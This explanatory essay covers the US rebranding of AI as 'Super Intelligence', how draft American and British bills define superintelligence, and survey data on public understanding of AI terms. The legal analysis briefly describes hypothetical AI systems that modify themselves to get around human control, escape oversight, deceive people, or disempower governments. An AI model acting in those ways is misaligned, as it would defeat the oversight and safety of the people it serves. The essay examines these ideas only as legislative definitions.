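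In *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, the law firm Wiley warns that federal language may drift away from the terms in state laws, international standards and companies' own compliance rules. A firm that sells the federal government and California the same program for sorting benefit claims may have to call it SI on one form and AI on the other. The two terms cover the same programs for now, because the federal definition of SI refers to the definition of AI. If Congress adopts a new definition, a lawyer will have to check whether that is still true.

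### Whether the label is fair

One of the two reasons the White House gave for the change was that "artificial" is misleading. Trump called the word "fake" on the day he signed the order, according to *Apparently AI Wasn't Trumpy Enough*, in the newsletter What Did Trump Do Today? (2026). Stanciuc reports that the administration, in its fact sheet, objects to the suggestion that these tools only copy human thinking.

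"Artificial" can mean fake, as in artificial leather, or real but made by people, as in artificial light. The computer scientist John McCarthy used it in the second sense when he introduced "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop, as the name for a field whose goal was to build real intelligence.

The other reason was that AI had outgrown its name. According to the order, today's leading systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" and help people do what was previously impossible in science and medicine. This argument has considerable merit, since the Navier–Stokes proof was a superhuman result and the term "artificial intelligence" covers both the system that found it and a program that suggests the next song. Guy Zidkia, who runs the company mylo AI, told Newsweek that the new term acknowledges where the technology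 is already heading.

But progress toward superintelligence doesn't mean current models have reached it. They probably don't yet meet Zidkia's own definition, which is surpassing the best human minds in virtually every field. The order is similarly hedged, describing systems that "increasingly represent" a new era.

The larger problem is that the order's reasons for the new name apply to only a few models, but it renames every program that meets the statutory definition. If it had reserved "Super Intelligence" for systems that outperform the best experts in several sciences, people could have argued about whether that bar was too low, as they do with any definition of ASI. Because the label instead covers even the weakest of these programs, officials can't use it to single out the strongest.

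"Superintelligence" was already in use before Trump's order, a problem his other renamings didn't have. When he renamed the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America, no other gulf had that name, and everyone still knew which water he meant. Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) raised the problem with "superintelligence" a week before the order.

The president still partly uses the term in its older sense. Giella reports that on 4 December the president again called "super" the more accurate word, but added that AI "might be too super" at times and urged some caution.

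### The argument that the word is promotion

Lawler (2026), in *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, treats the new name as part of an effort by Trump and technology executives to change how people feel about AI. On this account, "super" makes AI, a product many people distrust, sound bigger and better, as the prefix does in "supermarket" or "superfood".

An older, opposite criticism is that companies benefit from the frightening sense of the word. James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, made this case in his essay *The Politics of Superintelligence*, published in the magazine Noema in December 2025. He argues that talk of a coming superintelligence is a way of exercising power. If a godlike machine is inevitable, the few companies able to build it become the only ones who can save everyone from it, and governments turn to them for advice. Meanwhile,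 the public gives less attention to existing systems that help decide who gets a loan or welfare payments, or that monitor people at work. He says the harms from these systems have identifiable causes and that ordinary politics can deal with them.

In the A.V. Club article *What's behind Hollywood's—and Trump's—obsession with making AI "super"* (2026), Alex Cranz applies a similar argument to the renaming. Cranz thinks the industry has spent three years directing attention to AI's future and away from its present problems. She complains that even a well-informed television drama now includes an AI character who wants its safety team rehired to avert an apocalypse. She adds that McCarthy also chose "artificial intelligence" as marketing, which counts against treating the old name as a neutral scientific description.

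The company histories give this argument some support. Safe Superintelligence, whose name alludes to the technology's danger, raised billions of dollars without a product to sell. OpenAI said in its 2023 announcement that superintelligence might end humanity and that the company was preparing for it. A company that describes its future product as the most powerful technology ever invented is advertising that product, even if it also sincerely fears it.

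Still, a warning can be convenient for a company and also true. Tobacco companies would gain from a report that vaping is dangerous, but that wouldn't show whether the report was accurate. Many of the people who give the warning have nothing to sell. Jason Blazakis, in the Talking Points Memo opinion piece *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, who signed a statement with hundreds of others that compared the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war. Several heads of AI companies signed it too, which is O'Sullivan's point. But Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban those companies from building superintelligence, so they are unlikely to be speaking for the industry.

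Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Participants were more concerned about these present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

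This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry and that superintelligence uses it up. It answers O'Sullivan's argument about power less well. Reading a few headlines once differs from years of coverage, and a parliamentary committee has limited hours even if the public's concern is unlimited. If a committee spends its only hearing discussing extinction with three chief executives, it has no time to hear from people whose benefits a program wrongly stopped.

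The two accounts of promotion also can't both be right about every use of the word. If the word sells because it is frightening, a government that applies it to spam filters makes it less useful for selling. Different sellers probably want different things from it. A start-up raising money for a distant goal benefits when the word inspires awe, while a company that wants permission to build a data centre, or a president who wants voters to like the technology, benefits when it sounds cheerful and familiar. The cheerful use makes the word less awe-inspiring and less effective as a warning.

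### One word for a product and for a danger

The table applies three definitions to the same four systems.

| System | Trump's order: "Super Intelligence" | Microsoft: "humanist superintelligence" | Bostrom, 2014: "superintelligence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Yes | No | No |
| Leading language model of late 2026 | Yes | Unclear, because Microsoft set no threshold | Probably not |
| Program that diagnoses better than any doctor and does nothing else | Yes | Yes, if it stays within its limits | No, it covers one field |
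| System far ahead of people at nearly everything, which nobody can control | Probably | No | Yes |

The last row is marked "probably" because the federal statute refers to "human-defined objectives". A system that had developed its own goals might fall outside that definition, though its developers would presumably have given it some initial objective. Bostrom and Microsoft classify the last two systems differently. Microsoft's term covers the helpful specialist but excludes the uncontrollable generalist, which is the kind of system researchers mean when they warn about superintelligence.

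Someone who doesn't follow AI could read in the same week that the White House is running a competition for children to explore "Super Intelligence" and that Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence. Giella mentions both in one article. A reader who assumes that the word has one meaning may think Sanders wants to take chatbots out of schools and dismiss him as a crank, or may think the government has already built the machine that researchers fear and is giving it to children. Readers also seem likely to stop noticing the word after a year of seeing "Super Intelligence" in press releases about supply chains and grant awards.

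Spelling helps a little to distinguish the two meanings. The government writes two capitalised words, and the industry usually writes one word in lower case. But the two spellings sound the same when spoken, and companies that adopt "SI" on an earnings call may mean either.

A more reliable check is to replace "superintelligence" with "AI" and see whether the sentence still means the same thing. The meaning stays the same in "The department made awards to advance AI for science", which accurately describes the Department of Energy's announcement. "Sanders wants to ban AI" is false, because he called for a ban only on superintelligence and a pause for other advanced systems. Meta's "personal superintelligence" is harder to judge, because "personal AI" fits the helpful assistant in Zuckerberg's letter but fits poorly with the system he defined for investors that afternoon.

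## How draft laws define artificial superintelligence

Sanders's bill would ban superintelligence, and people who build or deploy one could go to prison for up to 20 years, so the bill needs a definition that a court could apply to a particular system. Lawmakers in the United States and Britain have proposed several definitions since September 2025. These definitions differ on how capable a superintelligence must be and whether intelligence matters at all.

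### Three bills with different purposes

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025. The bill would require developers of the largest AI systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, and those who refused would pay at least $1 million a day. It would not ban superintelligence, but the programme would advise Congress on whether AI might become superintelligent and what to do if that looked likely, with nationalisation as one option.

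Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and released the bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, and would pause work on other advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules for them.

ControlAI, a campaign group, drafted the British *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* for the Labour MP Alex Sobel. The bill would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate a superintelligence, or to recklessly risk developing one. An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could pay £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The clauses discussed here are from ControlAI's draft, and the version for Parliament may differ in detail.

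A vague definition does less harm in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, where testers would mainly use it to decide what to look for, than in the other two bills, where it helps determine whether someone has committed a serious crime.

### The two American definitions

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a system counts as artificial superintelligence only if it has all three of these characteristics, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

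- **Autonomy:** it can enable software to work effectively by itself for long periods, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
- **Ability:** it can enable software to match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- **Self-modification:** it can enable software "to potentially exhibit the capacity" to change or improve its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control, which would pose unprecedented risks to humanity.

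The bill is stricter than the best-known research definitions in one respect, since they require neither autonomy nor self-modification. But it sets a much lower threshold for ability. Good's definition requires a machine that can far surpass the cleverest person, while Hawley and Blumenthal's bill requires only one that matches people.

The words "potentially" and "plausibly" also make the self-modification condition easier to meet. A coding agent that can edit and run the programs used to train AI models might qualify even if it has never modified its own software.

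The phrase "can easily be modified" closes a loophole. A language model without tools can't work by itself for a week, but a programmer could put it in an agent loop in an afternoon. Without the phrase, a developer could remove the loop before an inspection and put it back afterwards. But the bill doesn't define "easily", so it's unclear whether the phrase also covers a model that would need three months of extra training.

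*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary that accompanied Sanders and Casar's announcement, defines a superintelligence as a system that meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can "match or exceed" human mental performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify it to do so. The second is that it could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

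The summary's ability test closely follows the wording of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, but changes "most domains" to "a broad range". The summary also drops the autonomy and self-modification conditions, so a system that matches people at many kinds of work counts as a superintelligence under the summary even if it can't act alone or alter itself.

Neither definition specifies which humans a system has to match. The average adult can't draft a sound commercial contract, so a model could match the average adult at contract drafting and still be useless to a law firm. The leading models of late 2026 probably match the average adult at most desk work, but they still do worse than experts at some of it, such as designing research. Whether they meet the ability test therefore depends on whether they are compared with average adults or experts, which the drafters left to the courts to decide.

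### Whether the Sanders–Casar ban covers AGI

The main objection to the summary's wording is that it covers AGI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) notes that people usually place AGI below superintelligence. A system that matches people across a broad range of tasks sounds like AGI, or possibly something less capable.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and Brockman said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If he was right, the summary's definition probably covered a product that had just gone on sale. The new department would also supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence", so a company could lose a model that few researchers would call superintelligent.

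In the press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office set a higher bar. It referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence", which excludes systems that only equal people.

The bill also seems to set a higher bar than the summary. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could destroy or disempower humanity. The Associated Press reporter who saw the bill first likewise wrote that it covers a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Both are paraphrases, and a journalist could easily shorten the summary's "match or exceed" to "exceed", so the change from "a broad range" to "most" is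 the clearer difference.

Even the higher bar only partly answers the objection. OpenAI's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Such a system would probably also outperform humans in most tasks, so the ban would cover it. But a system could meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition just by matching a well-educated adult.

A supporter of the ban could reply that it should cover AGI. If an AGI could help design a much more capable successor within months, a ban that began only at superintelligence would come too late. Sanders argued along these lines when he told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products "even more advanced". That is a reasonable argument for banning AGI, but it doesn't justify calling the result a ban on superintelligence, because someone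 who wants to prohibit a machine that could overpower humanity may not want to prohibit one about as capable as a good accountant.

Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI, and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. His statement doesn't settle whether researchers could use a general system as capable as they are. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the two lawmakers deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he didn't endorse the ban and wanted "a more measured approach".

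### The British definition

ControlAI's draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities, which are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The draft doesn't make clear whether a system must be able to defeat all four, but one is probably enough, since the list only identifies which bodies count as authorities. The draft doesn't mention the system's intelligence or human performance.

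Sobel has defended the bill in similar terms, and the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes him as saying that a superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command". A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that no state has an interest in a technology that would strip all states of their sovereignty. People with this concern care much less about a system's exam score than about whether the police can still do their jobs.

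This approach has advantages. It avoids the argument about whether intelligence is a single scale, and nobody has to decide how many tasks a system must perform better on. It also compares AI with organisations instead of individuals.

But whether an AI meets the definition depends on the country's defences as well as on the AI. Suppose a program can shut down every police radio in Britain through one software flaw, and so counts as a superintelligence. Once engineers fix the flaw, it no longer counts as one, although nobody has changed the program.

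The draft may also cover systems that hardly anyone would call superintelligent. It defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers didn't fully specify, which could include the software that guides a swarm of attack drones. If the swarm could defeat British forces, its software would qualify as superintelligent, even if it couldn't do simple tasks outside combat.

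Testing is difficult too. A government laboratory could test whether a system breaks into a copy of a police network, but it can't realistically test whether the system could subvert the Cabinet.

Sobel has also proposed a different definition, in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that ControlAI helped him with. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the change would let a minister order data centres in the UK to shut down as a last resort in an AI emergency. The amendment defines a superintelligence as an AI system able to endanger national security by itself, escape human oversight and "upend international stability". ControlAI says that more than ten MPs from several parties support the amendment, and that its definition of superintelligence could be the first in law anywhere.

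The amendment requires a system to be able to act autonomously and escape oversight, while the draft bill requires neither. A program that could cripple the army only if a criminal gang directed it would be a superintelligence under the bill but not under the amendment. The switch would reach only data centres in Britain, so it would not affect a system running on servers in Ireland.

### Three imagined systems

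Three imagined systems show how much the definitions differ. The first, a broad expert, is as good as an experienced professional at most mental work and can run long projects, but it can't alter itself or evade its operators' control. The second is a hacking system that could disable British police and military networks but can't do anything else. The third is an obedient superintelligence that is far better than any person at nearly everything and has always done what its owners asked.

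| System | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Sanders–Casar summary | ControlAI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad expert | No | Yes | No |
| Hacking system | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Obedient superintelligence | Probably | Yes | Probably |

The broad expert meets the autonomy and ability conditions in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill but not the self-modification condition. That could change if its developers could easily enable it to rewrite its own software. The Sanders–Casar summary covers it because it matches people across a broad range of tasks, even though it can't escape. The Sanders–Casar bill itself appears to set a higher bar, which might exclude the broad expert because it equals experienced professionals but doesn't exceed them, though it does exceed almost everyone else. It isn't a superintelligence under ControlAI's draft because it can't overcome any of the authorities.

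The hacking system fails the Hawley–Blumenthal ability condition because it has only one skill. Testers might still report it as a danger, because the bill separately covers threats to critical infrastructure. The system also fails the ability test in the Sanders–Casar summary, so whether it meets that definition depends on the word "disempowerment". Disabling Britain's networks for a week would be a disaster, but humanity would still be in charge. A version that attacked American networks would be a harder case, because the summary counts "undermining the U.S. government" as a way of disempowering humanity, and a prosecutor could argue that a large enough attack does this.

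ControlAI's draft covers the hacking system, even though a person chooses the targets, because the system can make the police and the armed forces ineffective. The ban also binds the Crown (the British state), so the armed forces couldn't lawfully build such a system.

The obedient superintelligence is the hardest of the three to classify. It clearly meets the Sanders–Casar ability test. Whether it meets the other two definitions depends on whether they cover what a system can do or only what it is likely to do. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill refers to a "capacity" for self-modification that could get around human control, and ControlAI's draft refers to "capabilities" against the authorities. A system far beyond human ability presumably has both, even if it has never used them. Its owners might argue that years of obedience make escape implausible, and a court would have to decide whether that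 matters.

These laws have good reason to give obedience little weight, because an obedient system would also obey a thief or an owner who wanted to overthrow the government. Someone might also retrain it to behave differently. A ban that covered only systems outside human control would not apply to an obedient system until it stopped obeying.

### Counting operations

All these definitions are hard to apply before a system exists, so the bills also use criteria that an inspector can measure earlier. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill requires developers to take part in testing if they train a system with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations such as an addition or multiplication). According to Stan, the Sanders–Casar pause applies from 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many.

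Engineers often estimate this number with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The Sanders–Casar pause would apply to this model, but the Hawley–Blumenthal testing requirement would not.

A company can do this calculation before it starts training, and an inspector can check the result against the number of chips and how long they ran. But nobody can be sure in advance whether the finished model will match people in most fields.

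But the number of operations used to build a system doesn't measure what it can do. If better methods halved the operations needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 5 × 10²⁵ in two years. It would be just as capable but fall below the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a resolution approving it.

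The threshold also doesn't reflect how people use a model after training. The number of training operations is the same whether a company runs one copy of the model or a million. A hacking system might need far fewer operations than the threshold, while a weather model above it would have to undergo testing even though it could only forecast the weather.

For these reasons, a compute threshold works better for deciding which systems to examine than for deciding which are superintelligent. Both American bills use it this way and define superintelligence separately. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes an example treaty, also expresses its limits as thresholds for training compute. It acknowledges that checking whether countries comply could leak sensitive information.

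ControlAI's draft would require the Home Secretary to list computing power as a "precursor resource", but it doesn't set a numerical threshold. Large suppliers that the government designates would then have to record who uses their computers, how much and, if known, for what purpose.

### Precursor skills

The British draft relies more heavily on four "precursor skills", abilities that suggest a system is getting closer to superintelligence:

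- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful actions
- obtaining money or other financial resources
- developing dangerous technology, such as biological weapons

A system has one of these skills only if it can use the skill independently. A person doesn't count as directing the system if they only supply a password or carry out its instructions, or if their involvement is "nominal or perfunctory". Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, including filtering training data and not rewarding their use during training.

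These skills are much easier to test than an AI's ability to defeat the army. A laboratory can measure how often a model breaks into a practice network without help, then repeat the test on the next version. The draft would let ministers set thresholds for such tests, but these would count only as evidence on the legal question of whether an expert would consider the improvement "meaningful".

The draft treats any activity designed to materially improve a precursor skill as helping to develop a superintelligence, which carries the same penalties as building one. A prosecutor could therefore rely on the precursor skills instead of the definition of superintelligence, and might never have to show that a system could overcome the police or the government.

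This makes the law easier to enforce, but also much broader. For example, a firm might build an agent to run online shops, choosing the stock, setting the prices and paying for its own servers from the profits. On a literal reading, the agent has the financial skill because it can independently obtain enough money to buy services. An engineer who deliberately made it better at earning money could face the penalties for developing a superintelligence, even if the agent sold only ordinary goods. Intending the work to be beneficial is no defence. An individual can escape liability by proving that they did not intend to contribute to an offence, could not reasonably have known that they might, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

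The draft also bans work towards automated AI research, which it calls a "precursor accelerant", with the same maximum penalties as for superintelligence. The ban applies when AI systems do a substantial part of the research and shape its aims or methods without a person's approval before each important stage. Unlike the draft's definition of precursor skills, the ban does not rule out token human involvement, so a laboratory could apparently comply by having a researcher approve each stage, even if each approval took only seconds.

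The Sanders–Casar bill has its own list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call reports three: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying one's own functions. Roll Call describes a ban on systems with these characteristics, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign. The difference matters because almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie, so a ban on every system capable of deception would cover much more than superintelligence.

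The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has a similar problem with its definition of "loss of control", which lists seven kinds of behaviour and requires only one. The list includes behaving contrary to instructions and operating beyond the intended scope. A chatbot that writes two sentences when its operator asked for one would technically qualify, even though the operator can switch it off at any time. Such a broad definition does limited harm in a bill about collecting test results, but it would be a serious flaw in a criminal law.

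### Where the bills stand

None of the three bills looks close to becoming law. The Senate referred the Hawley–Blumenthal bill to its commerce committee on the day the senators introduced it. The Sanders–Casar bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and Cappelletti reported that it faced "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

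Sobel was due to propose the British bill on 8 September 2026 (MLex, 2026, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*). It is a private member's bill, a type that rarely passes without the government's support. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, but the government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In November the Welsh MP Ben Lake was preparing to lead the first House of Commons debate on regulating advanced AI (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*).

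## What the public understands by these words

Politicians who want to restrict superintelligence can cite polls in which most Americans share their worries, but the people polled may understand the words differently from the pollster or the politician. None of the surveys described here asked people to explain "AI agent", "retrieval-augmented generation" or "superintelligence", and nearly all questioned only Americans. They do show what people associate with "AI", how well people understand chatbots, and how much a change of wording can alter their answers.

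### What "AI" brings to mind

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* surveyed 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026 and found that 96% had heard or read at least a little about AI. The share who had heard a lot was 48%, up from 26% in 2022.

The questionnaire from Pew Research Center (2026) then asked for "the first type of artificial intelligence (AI) that comes to mind". People answered in their own words, and Pew sorted the answers into categories. These are the ones that at least 3% of people gave:

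| First answer | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Chatbots, including brand names | 29% |
| Robots and science fiction | 8% |
| Images and videos | 7% |
| Generative AI and language models | 6% |
| The internet or technology generally | 4% |
| A negative view of AI | 4% |
| Search engines | 3% |

These categories cover only 61% of adults. The rest gave rarer answers or none, so no single picture of AI is close to universal. Agents are not on the list, though some people who answered "ChatGPT" may use it as an agent. A first association also isn't a definition, since someone who thinks of ChatGPT first may know that spam filters use AI too.

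The University of South Carolina's *AI Public Opinion Tracker at USC* found in December 2025 that 90% of US adults knew of specific tools such as ChatGPT. Its researchers argue that for many people a single chatbot now represents AI as a whole. If they are right, many people asked about "regulating AI" will think of a program that drafts emails, and a smaller group will think of *The Terminator*.

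Even answers about how often people use AI depend on what they count as use. Pew asked how often people "interact with" AI, and 36% said at least several times a day. In April, the polling company YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans how often they "use" AI tools, and only 18% said daily. YouGov's question listed recommendation systems and voice assistants as examples, so it wasn't limited to chatbots. "Use" may suggest a deliberate choice, whereas someone who sees an AI summary above their search results has interacted with AI without choosing to. The two surveys also had different samples and answer options, which could account for some of the gap. In a heading in its article, YouGov wrote that more than four in five Americans use AI every day, but the 81% it was referring to is the share who have ever used it.

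### Knowing a term and understanding a system

YouGov also asked people to say, without looking it up, what "LLM" stands for. Only 34% correctly answered "large language model", and 48% weren't sure. Among Generation Z, 60% got it right, compared with 18% of Baby Boomers. Using AI made less difference than age, as 41% of daily users knew.

This is a test of vocabulary. Someone who has never seen the abbreviation "LLM" may have learned from experience to check every date a chatbot gives them, while someone who knows what it stands for may still hand in an essay with invented quotations. When YouGov showed the journalist Taylor Lorenz the questions, she similarly said that people don't need to know the abbreviation to use an LLM or understand what it's for.

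A better test is to ask what a chatbot does. The Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the research firm Tavern Research did this in August 2025 with 2,301 US adults. They published their data, and the blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses the answers. Most people (86%) knew that chatbots write text and answer questions with it. Far fewer knew what happens when a chatbot responds to a question:

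| What the chatbot is doing | Share who chose this |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing which words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a human in the background writes | 6% |

The second answer is correct. Only 28% chose it, barely more than the 25% expected from random guessing among the four. But the database answer was too popular for people to have been guessing. Many seem to have had a definite but mistaken idea of how chatbots work.

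Regular users did no better: only 27% chose the right answer, and 44% chose the database. This may be partly because many chatbots now visibly search the web before they answer, which gives users some reason to say that chatbots look things up. But even with RAG, the language model writes a new answer instead of fetching a finished one.

People did somewhat better when asked how AI learns to write, and 39% chose the correct answer, that it reads huge amounts of text. A third thought programmers had written down rules for writing, and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions.

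According to the blog post, people who think of a chatbot as a database may trust it too much. That is plausible, but people also know that databases can be wrong. The misconception probably affects which errors they expect more than how much they trust the chatbot. Someone who imagines a database may expect an outdated address, but not a convincing address for a restaurant that never existed.

### What people know about hallucination

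The best evidence on the difference between knowing a word and understanding the problem comes from Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. The researchers, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 and asked how far they agreed with statements about AI:

| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
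| I know what people mean when they say AI is hallucinating | 40% | 38% | 23% |
| I have seen AI give me a wrong answer that sounded real | 53% | 22% | 25% |
| Even a definitive answer from AI might still be wrong | 74% | 5% | 20% |
| With a well-written prompt, AI will always tell the truth | 18% | 51% | 31% |
| If AI is connected to the internet, it will never make things up | 9% | 68% | 24% |

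40% said they knew what "hallucinating" meant, but 74% knew that a confident answer could be wrong. So at least a third of the sample must have recognised the problem without claiming to know the word for it, and recognising the problem is more useful for everyday safety than knowing the word.

The last statement resembles the strongest claims that companies have made for RAG, and few people believed it. But it contains the word "never", and people who know nothing about AI may reject it simply because most things go wrong sometimes. A harder question would be whether a chatbot that cites a real web page could still misreport what the page says, and some of the 68% who disagreed might get that wrong.

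The Searchlight survey asked people to choose the meaning of "hallucination" from a list. 51% chose correctly, while 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the system. Non-users did slightly better than users (52% to 49%). Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses. If there were four options and everyone who didn't know the meaning chose at random, about 35% actually knew it, which is close to the 40% who told Eom and colleagues that they knew.

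### "AI agent" in survey questions

Pollsters use the term "AI agent" without having established what people take it to mean. YouGov asked people to imagine "using an AI agent to shop for you" and to say how much it could spend without their final approval. A majority (56%) wouldn't let an AI shop for them at all. Another 24% wanted to approve every purchase, and 10% would allow purchases of more than $25 without approval.

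The question didn't define "AI agent", so some people probably imagined a program with their credit card number, while others may have imagined a chatbot that recommends shoes. But the mention of spending without approval was a strong clue to what the software could do, so the result is reasonable evidence that most Americans don't want software to spend their money unsupervised. It is weaker evidence about "AI agents", since people might have answered the same way about a "shopping program".

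Researchers can avoid this problem by supplying a definition, but the definition may influence the answers. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 200 US adults in April 2026, defined AI agents and social intelligence for respondents and showed them pictures of chatbots and robots. Its limitations section acknowledges that these may have shaped how people understood the subject. Someone who sees a picture of a chatbot beside the words "AI agent" will naturally count chatbots as agents, although OpenAI, for example, excludes simple chatbots from its definition.

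Eom and colleagues asked about autonomy without using the word "agent". About 42% agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", and 33% disagreed. Both groups could be right about the same program, since an agent can take its goal from a person and still choose its own steps. 22% agreed that such systems can make the right decisions without human supervision. 65% agreed that the systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions, though many of them may have meant the companies that make the systems.

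### One system under several names

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments on whether people judge the same system differently when only its name changes. The experiments were done before ChatGPT existed and, unlike the polls, involved mostly British participants.

In the first experiment, 397 people each rated a system described by one of ten terms. "Artificial intelligence" seemed less familiar, less controllable and more human-like than "computer program", and more capable than "algorithm" or "automated system". But the term made no significant difference when people compared the system with a human at 13 tasks, which ranged from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The researchers suggest that a direct comparison may lead people to treat every such system as "not a human".

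In the second experiment, 622 people read a short story about a worker called Chris. In one version, Chris works in a factory, and a system decides which machine part he should check. In the other, he works in a call centre, and a system judges his performance from recordings of his calls. The researchers used six names for the system and kept the rest of the text the same. Some people instead read that "a manager" made the decision.

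People rated the decision as fairer, and trusted it more, when the decision-maker was called an "algorithm" than when it was called "artificial intelligence". The name had no effect on their answers to a longer set of questions about the fairness of the procedure. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings of the six names in the call centre versions of the story and the worst in the factory versions. Each of the 14 versions had only about 44 readers, so the exact rankings aren't reliable.

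The choice of name can also lead two teams studying the same system to publish conflicting findings. An earlier study by Lee found no significant difference in trust between a human manager and an algorithm in the factory story. Langer and colleagues also found no significant difference when they called the system a "computer program" or a "robot", but they did find one when they called it "artificial intelligence" or, as Lee had, an "algorithm". With groups this small, a result can easily land on either side of the threshold for statistical significance, so this doesn't prove that people trust computer programs more than algorithms.

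These results give some reason to expect that the US government's change from "AI" to "Super Intelligence" will affect opinion, but they don't show in which direction. "Artificial intelligence" sounded more capable than "algorithm" but less trustworthy. A grander name might increase both effects, making a program that sorts benefit claims seem more capable to the public and also less trustworthy.

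Newer research looks at whole passages as well as names. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) used surveys to measure whether reading packets of text with human-like descriptions of AI affected participants' views on loss of control, jobs, safety testing and blame. In one question, participants considered who was responsible when a restaurant's chatbot gave a customer the wrong opening hours and the customer arrived to find the place closed. Participants also wrote about AI in their own words, so the researchers could check whether they had picked up the human-like language.

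### What people have in mind when they answer

Two polls from 2025 seem to contradict each other. Ipsos found that 42% of Americans said AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, while 41% said the opposite. Pew found that 50% were concerned about AI and 10% were excited. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* set out to explain the difference. On 30 October 2025, Second Raven asked 500 US adults the Ipsos question, and an AI interviewer then asked them what they had been thinking about when they answered.

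Most had thought of tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Others mentioned search engines, fitness trackers, medical tools or something futuristic. What mattered more was whether they had considered only the effects on individuals, such as saving time, or had also considered society:

| What people considered | Share of sample | More benefits | Not more benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects on individuals only | 64% | 62% | 10% |
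| At least some effects on society | 36% | 31% | 39% |

Together, these two groups produced the overall result of 50% to 20%. If two-thirds of people had considered society instead of about a third, and each group had answered in the same proportions as before, agreement would have fallen to about 41%. A news story that reminds people of job losses could therefore change a poll's result without changing anyone's view of the chatbot they use.

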